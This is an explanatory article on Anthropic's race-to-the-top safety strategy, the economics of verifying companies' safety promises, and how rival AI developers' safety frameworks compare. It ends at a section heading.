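# Anthropic's race-to-the-top strategy and its dependence on outside checks

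## What is the race-to-the-top strategy?

The race to the top is a theory about how one company can make a whole industry safer. It comes from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, and chiefly from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The theory is that if one developer follows high safety practices while its models still compete with the best, its competitors will feel pressure to match those practices. The name plays on "race to the bottom", the more familiar fear that competing firms will cut corners on safety because the others do.

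Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at the end of 2020. He gave the reasons in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The group had become convinced that AI systems improve predictably with more computation and data, and it doubted that OpenAI's leadership took seriously how much care such a technology demands. A few months earlier, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he had explained why he did not stay and argue, and that explanation contains most of the race-to-the-top theory. He said that trying to bend someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it works better to leave, act on one's own vision and do well at it, because then people copy it.

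### How the wording developed

Anthropic first set out its strategy in writing in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. The essay gives research reasons for working at the "frontier", meaning with the most capable models of the day. It argues that the worst safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI (training a model to follow a written set of principles), work only on large models. It adds that researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work with large models can produce convincing evidence of it.

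*Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety* contains little about how Anthropic might affect other companies. In his notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak complained that he found no explanation of why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, and no discussion of anyone's incentives, including Anthropic's.

The idea of leading by example appeared within months. In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, submitted to a US government agency in June 2023, Anthropic said it hoped to "set an example for other industry actors" by trying out voluntary safety practices and publishing them. The phrase "race to the top" also occurs in that document, but there it describes governments bringing their safety standards into line with one another.

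The theory had its name and present form by late 2024, when Amodei described it in the Fridman interview as pushing other companies to do the right thing by setting an example. His example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. One of Anthropic's early teams worked on it, and the company published the results but earned nothing from them for three or four years. Other companies then started interpretability teams, some because the work inspired them and some because they didn't want to look less responsible. Anthropic lost a hiring advantage as a result and had to find a new practice that the others lacked. Amodei counted this as success. In his account, it doesn't matter who wins or who started the race, as long as every company copies the others' good practices. He also wanted those practices to be good "in substance, not just an appearance".

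The company has since made the phrase one of its official values. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among them and says the company wants to keep setting the industry's standard and to drive others to do the same.

Amodei restated the theory twice in the autumn of 2026. On 21 October, he replied on X to a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, that by showing a company can build the technology responsibly, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in November, gives the fullest definition so far. In it, he writes that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He also tries to correct the misreading that it means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds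 unsafe AI. He compares the market-like forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they work without anyone directing them, and he thinks people underestimate them for that reason.

Across these statements, Anthropic and Amodei name four channels through which the pull is supposed to work:

- Customers may prefer a supplier whose practices they find reasonable.
- Recruits can choose among employers. Amodei says that he asks people who join Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down.
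- Regulators can make better rules when developers publish detailed analyses of risk, and can hold the whole industry to what most of it has already promised.
- Public reputation matters because no company wants to look like the irresponsible one.

The November essay also mentions that a company may publish a technical safety method and others may adopt it because it is useful, without any pressure to do so.

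### Two claims, one of them controversial

The theory combines the claim that a good example leads other developers to improve with the claim that the example should come from a leading company. A reader can accept either claim without the other.

Amodei's second claim is one of degree. According to a footnote in the November essay, the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that does not lead, but with less power. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reported him as saying that the strategy only works if the company is at the frontier. His actual words, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted on thezvi, were that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective" there. The claim still matters because it makes commercial success part of the safety plan.

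The strategy is controversial because a safety leader, the developer whose practices are supposed to set the standard, keeps its influence only by staying near the frontier. It must therefore train more capable models, buy chips and sell the results, and each of these steps pushes its competitors to move faster too. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up will see the strategy as adding to the danger it is meant to reduce. Readers raised this objection as soon as the 2023 essay appeared. In the forum discussion *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, one commenter asked what purpose the public release of Claude could serve when its only effect seemed to be to worsen an arms race.

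Anthropic acknowledges the problem. The 2023 essay calls it a difficult trade-off, and in November 2026 Amodei wrote of "a real tension", since a company that is ahead has more influence on the others but "also accelerates the field". The way Anthropic balances the two has changed. At first it was wary of being ahead. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the release was delayed by roughly six months because the company had not been sure it wanted to be the one to start a race. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had begun releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

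Calvin's complaints about Anthropic in October 2026 included its deals for $500 billion of computing capacity, a team designing its own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that a good fraction of what Calvin criticised followed from the race-to-the-top theory itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz similarly took the prospectus for the company's share offering to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves AI.

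Amodei's answer is hard to test from outside. If the theory calls for staying in front, a company that sincerely follows it and a company that merely wants to win will do many of the same things. They should act differently only when safety requires a sacrifice. Amodei points to such sacrifices, including the decision to keep a class of models called Mythos, which had strong hacking abilities, from general release between February and June 2026. He thinks this probably used up much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot through such choices, but he believes that in several cases other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced the company to make them. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what happened inside the company.

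### What the theory does not claim

Some critics complain that competitors have been slow to adopt Anthropic's practices. This complaint is relevant to how much the race to the top achieves, but nobody at Anthropic appears to have claimed that the strategy is enough to make AI safe.

Amodei has repeatedly said that leading by example must be combined with law. In the Fridman interview he gave two reasons. First, some dangers do not shrink in proportion to the number of careful companies. If three out of five developers are safe and the other two are not, the harm can still reach everyone. Second, voluntary plans work only if companies are willing to follow them, and he did not think anyone could trust companies, including Anthropic, to do so on their own. Without oversight of the industry, he said, "there's no guarantee that we'll do the right thing".

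Amodei's position has hardened since. In a January 2026 essay, which Glenn Lockwood excerpted, he expected commercial competition to make it ever harder for companies to work on the risk that AI systems act against their makers' wishes, and concluded that legislation was the only solution. In June he asked for binding rules modeled on aviation's, under which an aircraft must pass technical tests before it may fly. The November essay proposes principles for such a law. It still calls the race to the top a powerful way to counteract the race to the bottom, which is a weaker claim than saying the race to the top will win.

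### The documents

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable models of their time. Much of what outsiders know about these companies comes from a few kinds of documents the companies write about themselves.

A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, which it first published in September 2023 and rewrote in February 2026. The original version centered on if-then commitments. Anthropic tests each new model, and if the model shows a certain capability, the company must apply certain protections. Amodei told Fridman that the dangers were not yet there but were approaching fast, and that a company that imposes heavy precautions on harmless models soon loses its credibility. He argued that it should wait until a test shows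 danger and then impose strict precautions, with enough of a safety margin that it does not notice the danger too late.

A **threshold** is the level of capability or risk at which an "if" becomes true and the framework calls for stronger safeguards or further action. The RSP arranged its thresholds as "AI safety levels", modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said a model reaches the third level when an unskilled person, just by following its instructions, could do things with biological or chemical weapons that today would take something like a doctorate in virology. He thought that such a model, without safeguards, could raise the number of people capable of such harm from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. At that level, the company must make the model refuse to give such help and must protect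 it from theft.

A **system card** reports the results of testing a particular model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards often run to hundreds of pages, according to the January essay. Anthropic also periodically issues a broader **risk report**, in which it argues how large the risks from its models are, given its safeguards. Outsiders review parts of this report. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its legislative proposal of June 2026, laws in California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards. Anthropic wanted Congress to also require regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

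### Publishing and checking

That proposal rightly treats publication and evaluation as separate duties. Readers of a company's system card learn which tests the company chose to describe and how it interprets the results, but not whether it left out a test that went badly or whether the safeguards in daily use match those described. A system card can be very long and still include no **external verification**, which means that people outside the company check that it does what it says, using evidence the company does not control.

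Anthropic has accepted the distinction from the start, at least on paper. In the 2023 essay, it said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" about when it would develop stronger models, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. In a submission to the US government that June, it called for outside auditors with technical skill and good security. The 2026 proposal is more detailed. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

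Outsiders can watch a company in two ways. **Public scrutiny** comes from critics, journalists and watchdog groups, who rely on published documents and leaks. Calvin's criticism is an example, and part of it concerned a leaked Anthropic draft bill. These outsiders need no permission, but they rarely see test records or internal discussions. Companies have some legitimate reasons to withhold such material. According to the 2023 submission, wide disclosure could give away trade secrets, speed up the race between developers, or show attackers where a system is weak.

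Review with inside access is meant to address this difficulty. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with almost the same access as an employee, and can examine evidence that the company would never publish. Amodei proposed the arrangement for the whole industry in September 2026. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported that the evaluators would see internal tools and the company's process for assessing risk, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Amodei wrote that by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. This access depends on the company's consent unless a law requires it.

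Amodei asks for outsiders to watch the industry, and he presents them as an addition to the race to the top, a safeguard for cases where leading by example fails. But customers, recruits and competitors can respond only to what they believe the leader is doing, and much of that belief comes from the leader's own account. Amodei trusts that researchers, at least, are sophisticated enough to look at substance. If they cannot see what the leader actually does, a good reputation might have the same effect whether or not the leader has earned it. The theory itself may therefore need someone to check the leader.

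## How would one company's safety practices spread, and what must outsiders be able to see?

Amodei's market-like forces can spread a safety practice from Anthropic to its competitors only if several things happen in order. Anthropic must first adopt a practice that takes money or time, or loses it sales. An audience such as customers or recruits must then learn of the practice and reward the company for it. Competitors must see the reward, connect it with the practice and adopt the practice too. A government may then make the practice compulsory, which extends it to companies that the reward did not persuade. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei hoped the Responsible Scaling Policy would press competitors into similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation.

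Safety practices can fail to spread even where nothing is secret. Dubach reports in *Two Anthropics* that investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $380 billion in February 2026. A competitor cannot easily tell how much of that rise came from Anthropic's reputation for safety and how much from models that customers find useful. If it credits the models, it will copy them rather than the safety practices.

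Making a safety practice law matters because other companies must then follow it whether or not they admire it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and market forces had together raised the minimum standard. Max Tegmark, who founded the campaign group Future of Life Institute, applied the same reasoning to AI in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). He argued that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

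### What each audience has to know

*Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* gives the company's case that customer demand can spread safety practices. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that customers want AI to be reliable and safe as well as capable, and that nobody asks for a less safe product. More than 300,000 startups, developers and companies were using some version of Claude at the time. She compared Anthropic reporting its models' limits, and the "jailbreaks" that get past their safeguards, to a carmaker publishing its crash tests.

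The comparison holds for part of what Anthropic does, since anyone can try to make Claude misbehave, just as anyone can buy a car and crash it. But much of a developer's safety work is not in the product. Askell and colleagues pointed out that customers cannot directly evaluate the safety of aviation software and will have the same trouble with complex AI models. They also noted that some harm falls on people who never bought the product. When Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles in 2018 because of a possible brake fault, pedestrians were at risk as well as drivers. Even a perfectly informed customer might pay too little for safeguards that mostly protect strangers, such as those against engineered diseases.

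Customers seem to respond to what they can see. Axios reported that Anthropic's Claude app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company publicly stood up to the Pentagon. Some of the people who downloaded it may have just heard of Claude for the first time, but the episode still shows how quickly customers can act on a public event.

Recruits can learn more about a company's safety practices than customers can, because they can question people who already work there. Once hired, they also see things that no customer does, but they have to choose between offers before they have seen the inside of either company. Hiring puts pressure on a competitor only if recruits also know that the competitor lacks the practice.

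Regulators need enough detail to write a rule and enough evidence to judge whether it works. Askell and colleagues observed that regulators who cannot assess how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient. Until a law gives them powers of inspection, regulators depend largely on accounts that companies volunteer, and a rule modeled on such an account will miss whatever the account left out.

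The general public knows the least about a company's safety practices and relies on journalists and critics for information. Concern for its reputation gives a company a reason to behave well only if people hear about its failures.

### Visible and hidden practices

What an outsider can learn varies a great deal from one practice to the next.

| Practice | What anyone can check | What takes inside access |
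|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | The text and later changes to it | Whether staff follow it |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Whether the released model refuses a given request | How often users get around the refusals |
| Publishing safety research | The method, which other researchers can try | Results that the company held back |
| Protecting models from theft | Break-ins that become public | The state of the defences |
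| Limiting the use of unreleased models | Almost nothing | Which models staff use, for what, and under what controls |
| Judging whether a model has reached a threshold | The conclusion and the stated reasons | The full test results and any disagreement among staff |

Anyone can read a published policy or test whether a model refuses a request, so Anthropic's safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons are partly visible. It takes an inspector or a leak for outsiders to learn how good the company's internal security is, how it uses unreleased models, and whether it is honest when it judges if a model has crossed a threshold.

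Judgments about whether a model has reached a safety threshold are especially hard to check. In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's latest model had not yet reached the third safety level but was getting there. Nobody in the room could have known whether the tests supported him. He also explained that tests leave room for doubt because engineers cannot prove in advance how an AI model will behave, as they sometimes can with ordinary code, and because a company does not truly know what a model can do until a million people use it. People with a commercial interest in the answer therefore have to interpret incomplete evidence. An outsider who reads only their conclusion cannot tell whether a mistake was honest or influenced by that interest.

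*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examines how developers could make their safety claims checkable. Two of its authors, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark, later left OpenAI for Anthropic. The paper defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true people can judge using evidence and arguments. By that definition, "we ran these tests on this model before staff began using it" is verifiable if someone can see the records, but "we take safety seriously" is not. Its recommendations include outside audits, logs of how a company built and used a system, and precise measurement of the computing power a project used. Brundage and colleagues observe that passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions around aviation, not the manufacturers' publicity. They also concede that some important claims cannot be verified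 at all.

### The economics of hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how a market can collapse when buyers cannot judge quality. A seller knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", but the buyer does not, so all cars must sell at the same price.

In Akerlof's worked example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. If the price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, and the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. That car is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. Nobody trades at any other price either, because the average quality on offer is half the price, which makes the average car worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty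 includes the honest business it drives away, as well as the losses of the people it cheats.

The market for AI has not collapsed, because buyers can see that the models are useful. The danger applies to what buyers can't see. If they can't distinguish a careful company from a careless one, they won't pay extra for care, and the careful company spends money on it without earning more. Akerlof found that in such markets the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers, so part of any credit the careful company earns goes to AI companies in general.

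A careful company might try to stand out by doing something expensive. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that expense is not enough. He imagined an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the others are worth 2. Measured in the same units as pay, reaching education level y takes y in effort for the less productive group and y/2 for the more productive group. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a level y\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive won't get that much education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, so y\* must be above 1. The more productive will if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1, so y\* must be below 2. Between those limits, the employer can tell the two groups apart by their education, even if nobody learned anything useful at school. If education took the same effort for both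 groups, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

A published safety promise is a poor signal that a company is careful. A good signal should be easier for a careful company to send than for a careless one, but the careful company has to write the promise and keep it, while the careless one only has to write it. An outside inspection can reverse this, because opening the records does little harm to a company that has kept its word and a great deal to one that has not. Holding back a finished model may also be a good signal, since a company that cares about safety minds the lost sales less. But outsiders must know that the company chose the delay, and Mowshowitz disputes that some of Anthropic's sacrifices were voluntary.

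Akerlof listed several institutions that protect buyers from hidden defects, including guarantees, licences and brand names. Brands protect buyers because disappointed customers can shop elsewhere, but with some goods customers never discover the defects. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, set out the usual classification. Buyers can judge "search goods", such as clothes, by inspecting them before they pay, but can judge "experience goods", such as wine, only by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added "credence goods", whose quality buyers can't judge even afterwards. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair never learns whether the old part needed replacing.

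AI safety has elements of all three. Anyone can read a published policy before buying, and users learn from experience whether a model invents facts or refuses dangerous requests. Protection against a rare catastrophe is a credence good. If a year passes without a disaster, customers can't tell whether the company was careful or lucky. Waiting for a failure is a poor way to check because, as Askell and colleagues warned, the failure could be irreversible.

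*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models competition between suppliers whose customers lack the expertise to assess the service before or after they buy it. It finds no stable outcome without fraud. The result doesn't transfer directly to AI developers, who face scrutiny from journalists, departing employees and other experts as well as customers, but it does mean that competition alone doesn't prevent fraud when customers can't judge what they are buying.

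A better result is possible if companies can prove what they say. Athenarium's *Cars and lemons* quotes the economist David Autor, who described "full disclosure" as the reverse of the lemons case. The safest company opens its records, and audiences then assume that the silent ones are worse. The second safest now gains by opening its own records, and so on until only the worst has a reason to stay silent. This closely resembles the race to the top that Amodei describes. According to Autor, whether a market works this way or becomes a lemons market depends on whether companies can disclose credibly and how much disclosure costs.

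### When does keeping a promise pay?

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied how promises can hold when no court or other third party will enforce them and each side can only threaten to stop doing business. They thought this assumption most realistic for qualities that are hard to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger. A diner can taste a bad hamburger, but the people who reward a safety leader may never notice a lapse, so the company's incentive to keep its promises also depends on the chance that somebody exposes one.

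Suppose a company has promised a safety practice and its audiences believe it until someone shows otherwise. The company earns a reward r while they believe it is safe, and keeping the practice costs c. If the company lapses, outsiders expose the lapse with probability q, in which case the company loses r and suffers an extra loss L, such as lawsuits or resignations.

A company that keeps the practice ends up with r − c. One that quietly drops it saves c but risks exposure, and on average ends up with r − q(r + L). Keeping the practice therefore pays if

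q(r + L) ≥ c.

Suppose, for illustration, that r = 10, L = 5 and c = 3. Then q must be at least 3/15, or 0.2, so a one-in-five chance of exposure is enough to make a purely selfish company follow the practice. If competition doubles the cost of the practice to 6, the chance must reach 0.4. Competition could plausibly do this, because a month of extra testing costs more when a rival may release first. Askell and colleagues caution that being first is not always an advantage, and where it isn't, the pressure to skimp on safety is weaker.

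A bigger reward also helps. If r rises to 20 while c stays at 3, q needs to be only 0.12. But if q is zero, no reward is large enough, because the company collects it whether or not it keeps the practice. So more enthusiasm for safe AI among customers, recruits and the public cannot replace a way of catching lapses.

Inaccurate criticism weakens the incentive to be honest. If outsiders wrongly accuse an honest company with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f)(r + L) ≥ c. With f at 0.1 and the original numbers, the minimum q rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A critic who condemns the company whatever it does does not increase the difference between q and f.

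The formula treats q as fixed, but in what economists call an inspection game, the inspectors also decide how hard to look. The formula also assumes that audiences are trusting. If q were too low to make honesty worthwhile, sceptical audiences would realise this and stop believing any company's promises. The reward would then shrink for the honest company too, which gives a sincere leader a selfish reason to welcome inspection.

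### Real matching and matching in name

A competitor that sees Anthropic earn the reward can adopt the practice in full, match it in name, or do nothing. Matching in name means adopting the visible form of the practice, such as a published policy, without the substance. If the paperwork costs almost nothing and the reward is the same for both companies, adopting in full brings the competitor r − c, matching in name brings r − q(r + L) on average, and doing nothing brings zero. With r = 10 and L = 5 as before, the most profitable option depends on the cost of the practice, c, and the chance of exposure, q.

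| Cost of the practice | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | In name | Real | Real | Real |
| 6 | In name | In name | Real | Real |
| 12 | In name | In name | In name | None |

When exposure is unlikely, the competitor adopts a policy but doesn't follow it, whatever the practice costs. Every company then has a policy, and an observer who counts policies will conclude that the race to the top is working. Better scrutiny leads the competitor to follow its policy if the practice costs less than the reward. At a cost of 12, which is more than the reward, scrutiny only leads the competitor to drop its policy. The competitor is no safer than before, although the public now knows that it doesn't follow the practice. It will follow a practice this expensive only if the reward is larger or a law requires it.

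Safety practices that take little money or effort are likely to spread most easily. When a practice is demanding and outsiders can't see whether a company follows it, competitors are likely to copy mostly the wording. The speed at which they publish similar documents is therefore weak evidence for the race-to-the-top theory.

### The case for doing without inspectors

Most of this reasoning assumes that companies are selfish, which may be unfair. People who care about what their products do to the world run AI companies and work in them. Askell and colleagues found the assumption implausible and used it as a worst case. They also warned that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling.

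Anthropic's defenders can add that useful methods spread without pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei openly shares the company's safety research. A rival doesn't have to trust Anthropic to use a published method, because it can try the method on its own models and keep it if it works. People who change employers also take skills and expectations with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

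Amodei said at the CFR event that other companies had followed Anthropic's scaling policy within a few months. The idea spread even though no inspectorate existed.

This argument is strong for research methods and ideas in general, but much weaker for restraint. A rival can test whether a training method works, but it can't test whether Anthropic would delay a profitable model, and it gains no technical advantage by delaying its own. People who change jobs can bring a method with them, but not their old employer's security budget or its willingness to stop. Former employees who report what they saw there are an outside check of a sort, and they raise q in the exposure model.

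Staff who care reduce the need for inspection. Suppose keeping a promise is worth m to the company for moral reasons alone. The condition becomes q(r + L) + m ≥ c. With m = 2 and a cost of 3, q has to be only about 0.07, a third of what a selfish company would need. If competition doubles the cost to 6, the required q rises to about 0.27, four times as high. Unless m covers the whole cost, a conscientious company's good behaviour depends more on scrutiny as the race intensifies.

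Outsiders cannot observe m, and employees may not know it either. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges Anthropic's staff to ask whether the leadership would keep its promises to them if that meant falling behind in the race. Even employees cannot be certain of the answer until the leadership faces that choice.

### The leader must be able to see its competitors

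A safety leader also depends on outside checks of its competitors. It might be willing to slow down or hold back a model if they did the same, but not if they used the delay to overtake it. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which everyone prefers mutual restraint to a race, but each will hold back only if confident that the others will too.

An invented example shows how much confidence it takes. The numbers give the value of each outcome to the leader.

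| | Competitor holds back | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Leader races** | 3 | 2 |

The leader gets its best result when both hold back, so it has no wish to cheat. But if the chance that the competitor holds back is p, holding back is worth 4p to the leader and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. A sincere leader that puts the chance at one half will race, and so will a competitor with the same preferences and doubts. Each then sees the other racing and takes this as confirmation of its doubts.

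Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that help companies out of this trap. One is trust, which corresponds to p. The others concern the payoffs: a large shared gain from cooperation, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. In the example, changing any one of these payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the required p from two thirds to one half. If racing alone were worth 5 to the leader, however, no amount of trust would be enough, because the leader would want to cheat even if it knew its competitor was holding back. The companies would then need an enforcer as well as information.

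Verification is the most direct way to raise p. Brundage and colleagues say their tools should help answer, among other questions, whether a developer can verify that its competitors follow best practices and don't cut corners. They argue that a lack of verifiable claims could start or worsen a race to the bottom. They compare this to arms control, where no higher authority enforces the agreement and a state that suspects secret cheating has a reason to cheat first. They write that such agreements work best when the line between allowed and forbidden actions is clear, states can check on one another, and few states need to take part.

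AI companies only partly meet these conditions. At the CFR event, Amodei said that until recently only three, four or perhaps five companies, all American, could build frontier models. He then added the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose arrival complicates any arrangement that relies on American trust or American law. The line between acceptable and unacceptable development is also much less clear than the line between having a chemical weapon and not having one. Chips are the easiest part to monitor, according to Brundage and colleagues, because inspectors can count and track physical objects, while code and ideas are easy to copy.

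Competitors would have trouble inspecting one another, even if they were willing, because each would see the other's trade secrets. In the United States, such cooperation can also raise problems under antitrust law, which bars companies from restricting competition. American courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence for anticompetitive behaviour, though Brundage and colleagues think joint work is possible with the right safeguards. An independent inspector could solve part of the problem by telling each company whether the others had kept their word, without revealing how they build their models.

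## Have competitors matched Anthropic's practices?

Since Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, most of its main competitors have published their own safety frameworks. Anthropic often cites this as evidence that the race to the top works. But a company can easily copy a policy's wording, so the number of frameworks matters less than what companies commit to and whether they do it.

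### How safety frameworks spread

| Date | Framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (trial version) | 3 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 8 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Frontier AI Framework | 17 |
| February 2025 | xAI, draft Risk Management Framework | 17 |
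| August 2025 | xAI, revised version | 23 |

Amodei said that other companies had followed within a few months. That was true of OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI took almost a year and a half. xAI's first version was only a draft.

Governments contributed to this. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that kept the promise and six that had not, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

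The published frameworks typically name certain dangers, set thresholds, describe safeguards, set conditions for pausing, and identify who decides. Most cover two to four of these dangers: biological and similar weapons, hacking, manipulation of people, and loss of control over the AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has catalogued the frameworks' common elements without scoring them. But two companies' frameworks can share every element and still make very different commitments, because "we will pause" and "we may consider pausing" both count as pause clauses.

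### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the French organisation SaferAI, tried to measure the difference. They drew up 65 criteria based on how aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries manage risk, and scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on every criterion. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. Firm commitments earned higher scores than discretionary ones. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores. They used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework.

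| | Overall | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice of any company | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

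Anthropic scored highest, but its one-point lead over OpenAI means little because the scoring depends on judgement. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. The bottom row, which is easier to interpret, gives the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion. That company would score three times the median. If competitors were steadily copying one another's best commitments, as Amodei hopes, the gap ought to be smaller.

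Some features of Anthropic's framework are common elsewhere. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Other features have barely spread, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This executive approves training and release decisions and oversees the policy, and no other company scored above 25% for a comparable post. Anthropic got full marks for saying how often it will test its models, while seven companies scored 10% or less. It was also the only company to promise not to use contracts that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

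Cost alone can't explain this pattern, because naming a responsible executive costs little. But these features make it easier to hold a company to its word. Anyone who knows the testing schedule can see when the company misses a date, and a former employee who is free to talk can expose a lapse. A company that wanted the reputation without the obligation would leave these features out, but so would a company that had never thought of them.

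In some areas, competitors have practices that Anthropic could copy. OpenAI scored 90% for having a standing group that advises its leadership on safety, and 90% for having a board committee that can reverse the leadership's decisions. Amazon described its protections against model theft in far more detail than Anthropic did. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework, and scored 90% against Anthropic's 75%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write that framework. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because nobody presses them to follow through.

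No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without suppression. All twelve scored zero on this, Anthropic included.

Some competitors weakened their frameworks. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside "red teams" test its safeguards by attacking its systems to find faults. The August version said only that xAI "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to a statement that xAI may do so. Google DeepMind's earlier framework set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 replaced the number and dates with a reference to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Anthropic later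 dropped its own promise to pause unilaterally when it adopted version 3 of the RSP, but it explained its reasons at length.

The study can't show whether companies do what they have written. A careful company may score below a careless one if its document is shorter, and Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits. Lapses are occasionally visible without an audit. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a report on the model's testing, even though its framework committed it to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the version published the following month no longer contained them.

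Rankings can change when researchers consider companies' wider conduct as well as their frameworks. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch's broader rating gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### What companies could show the White House

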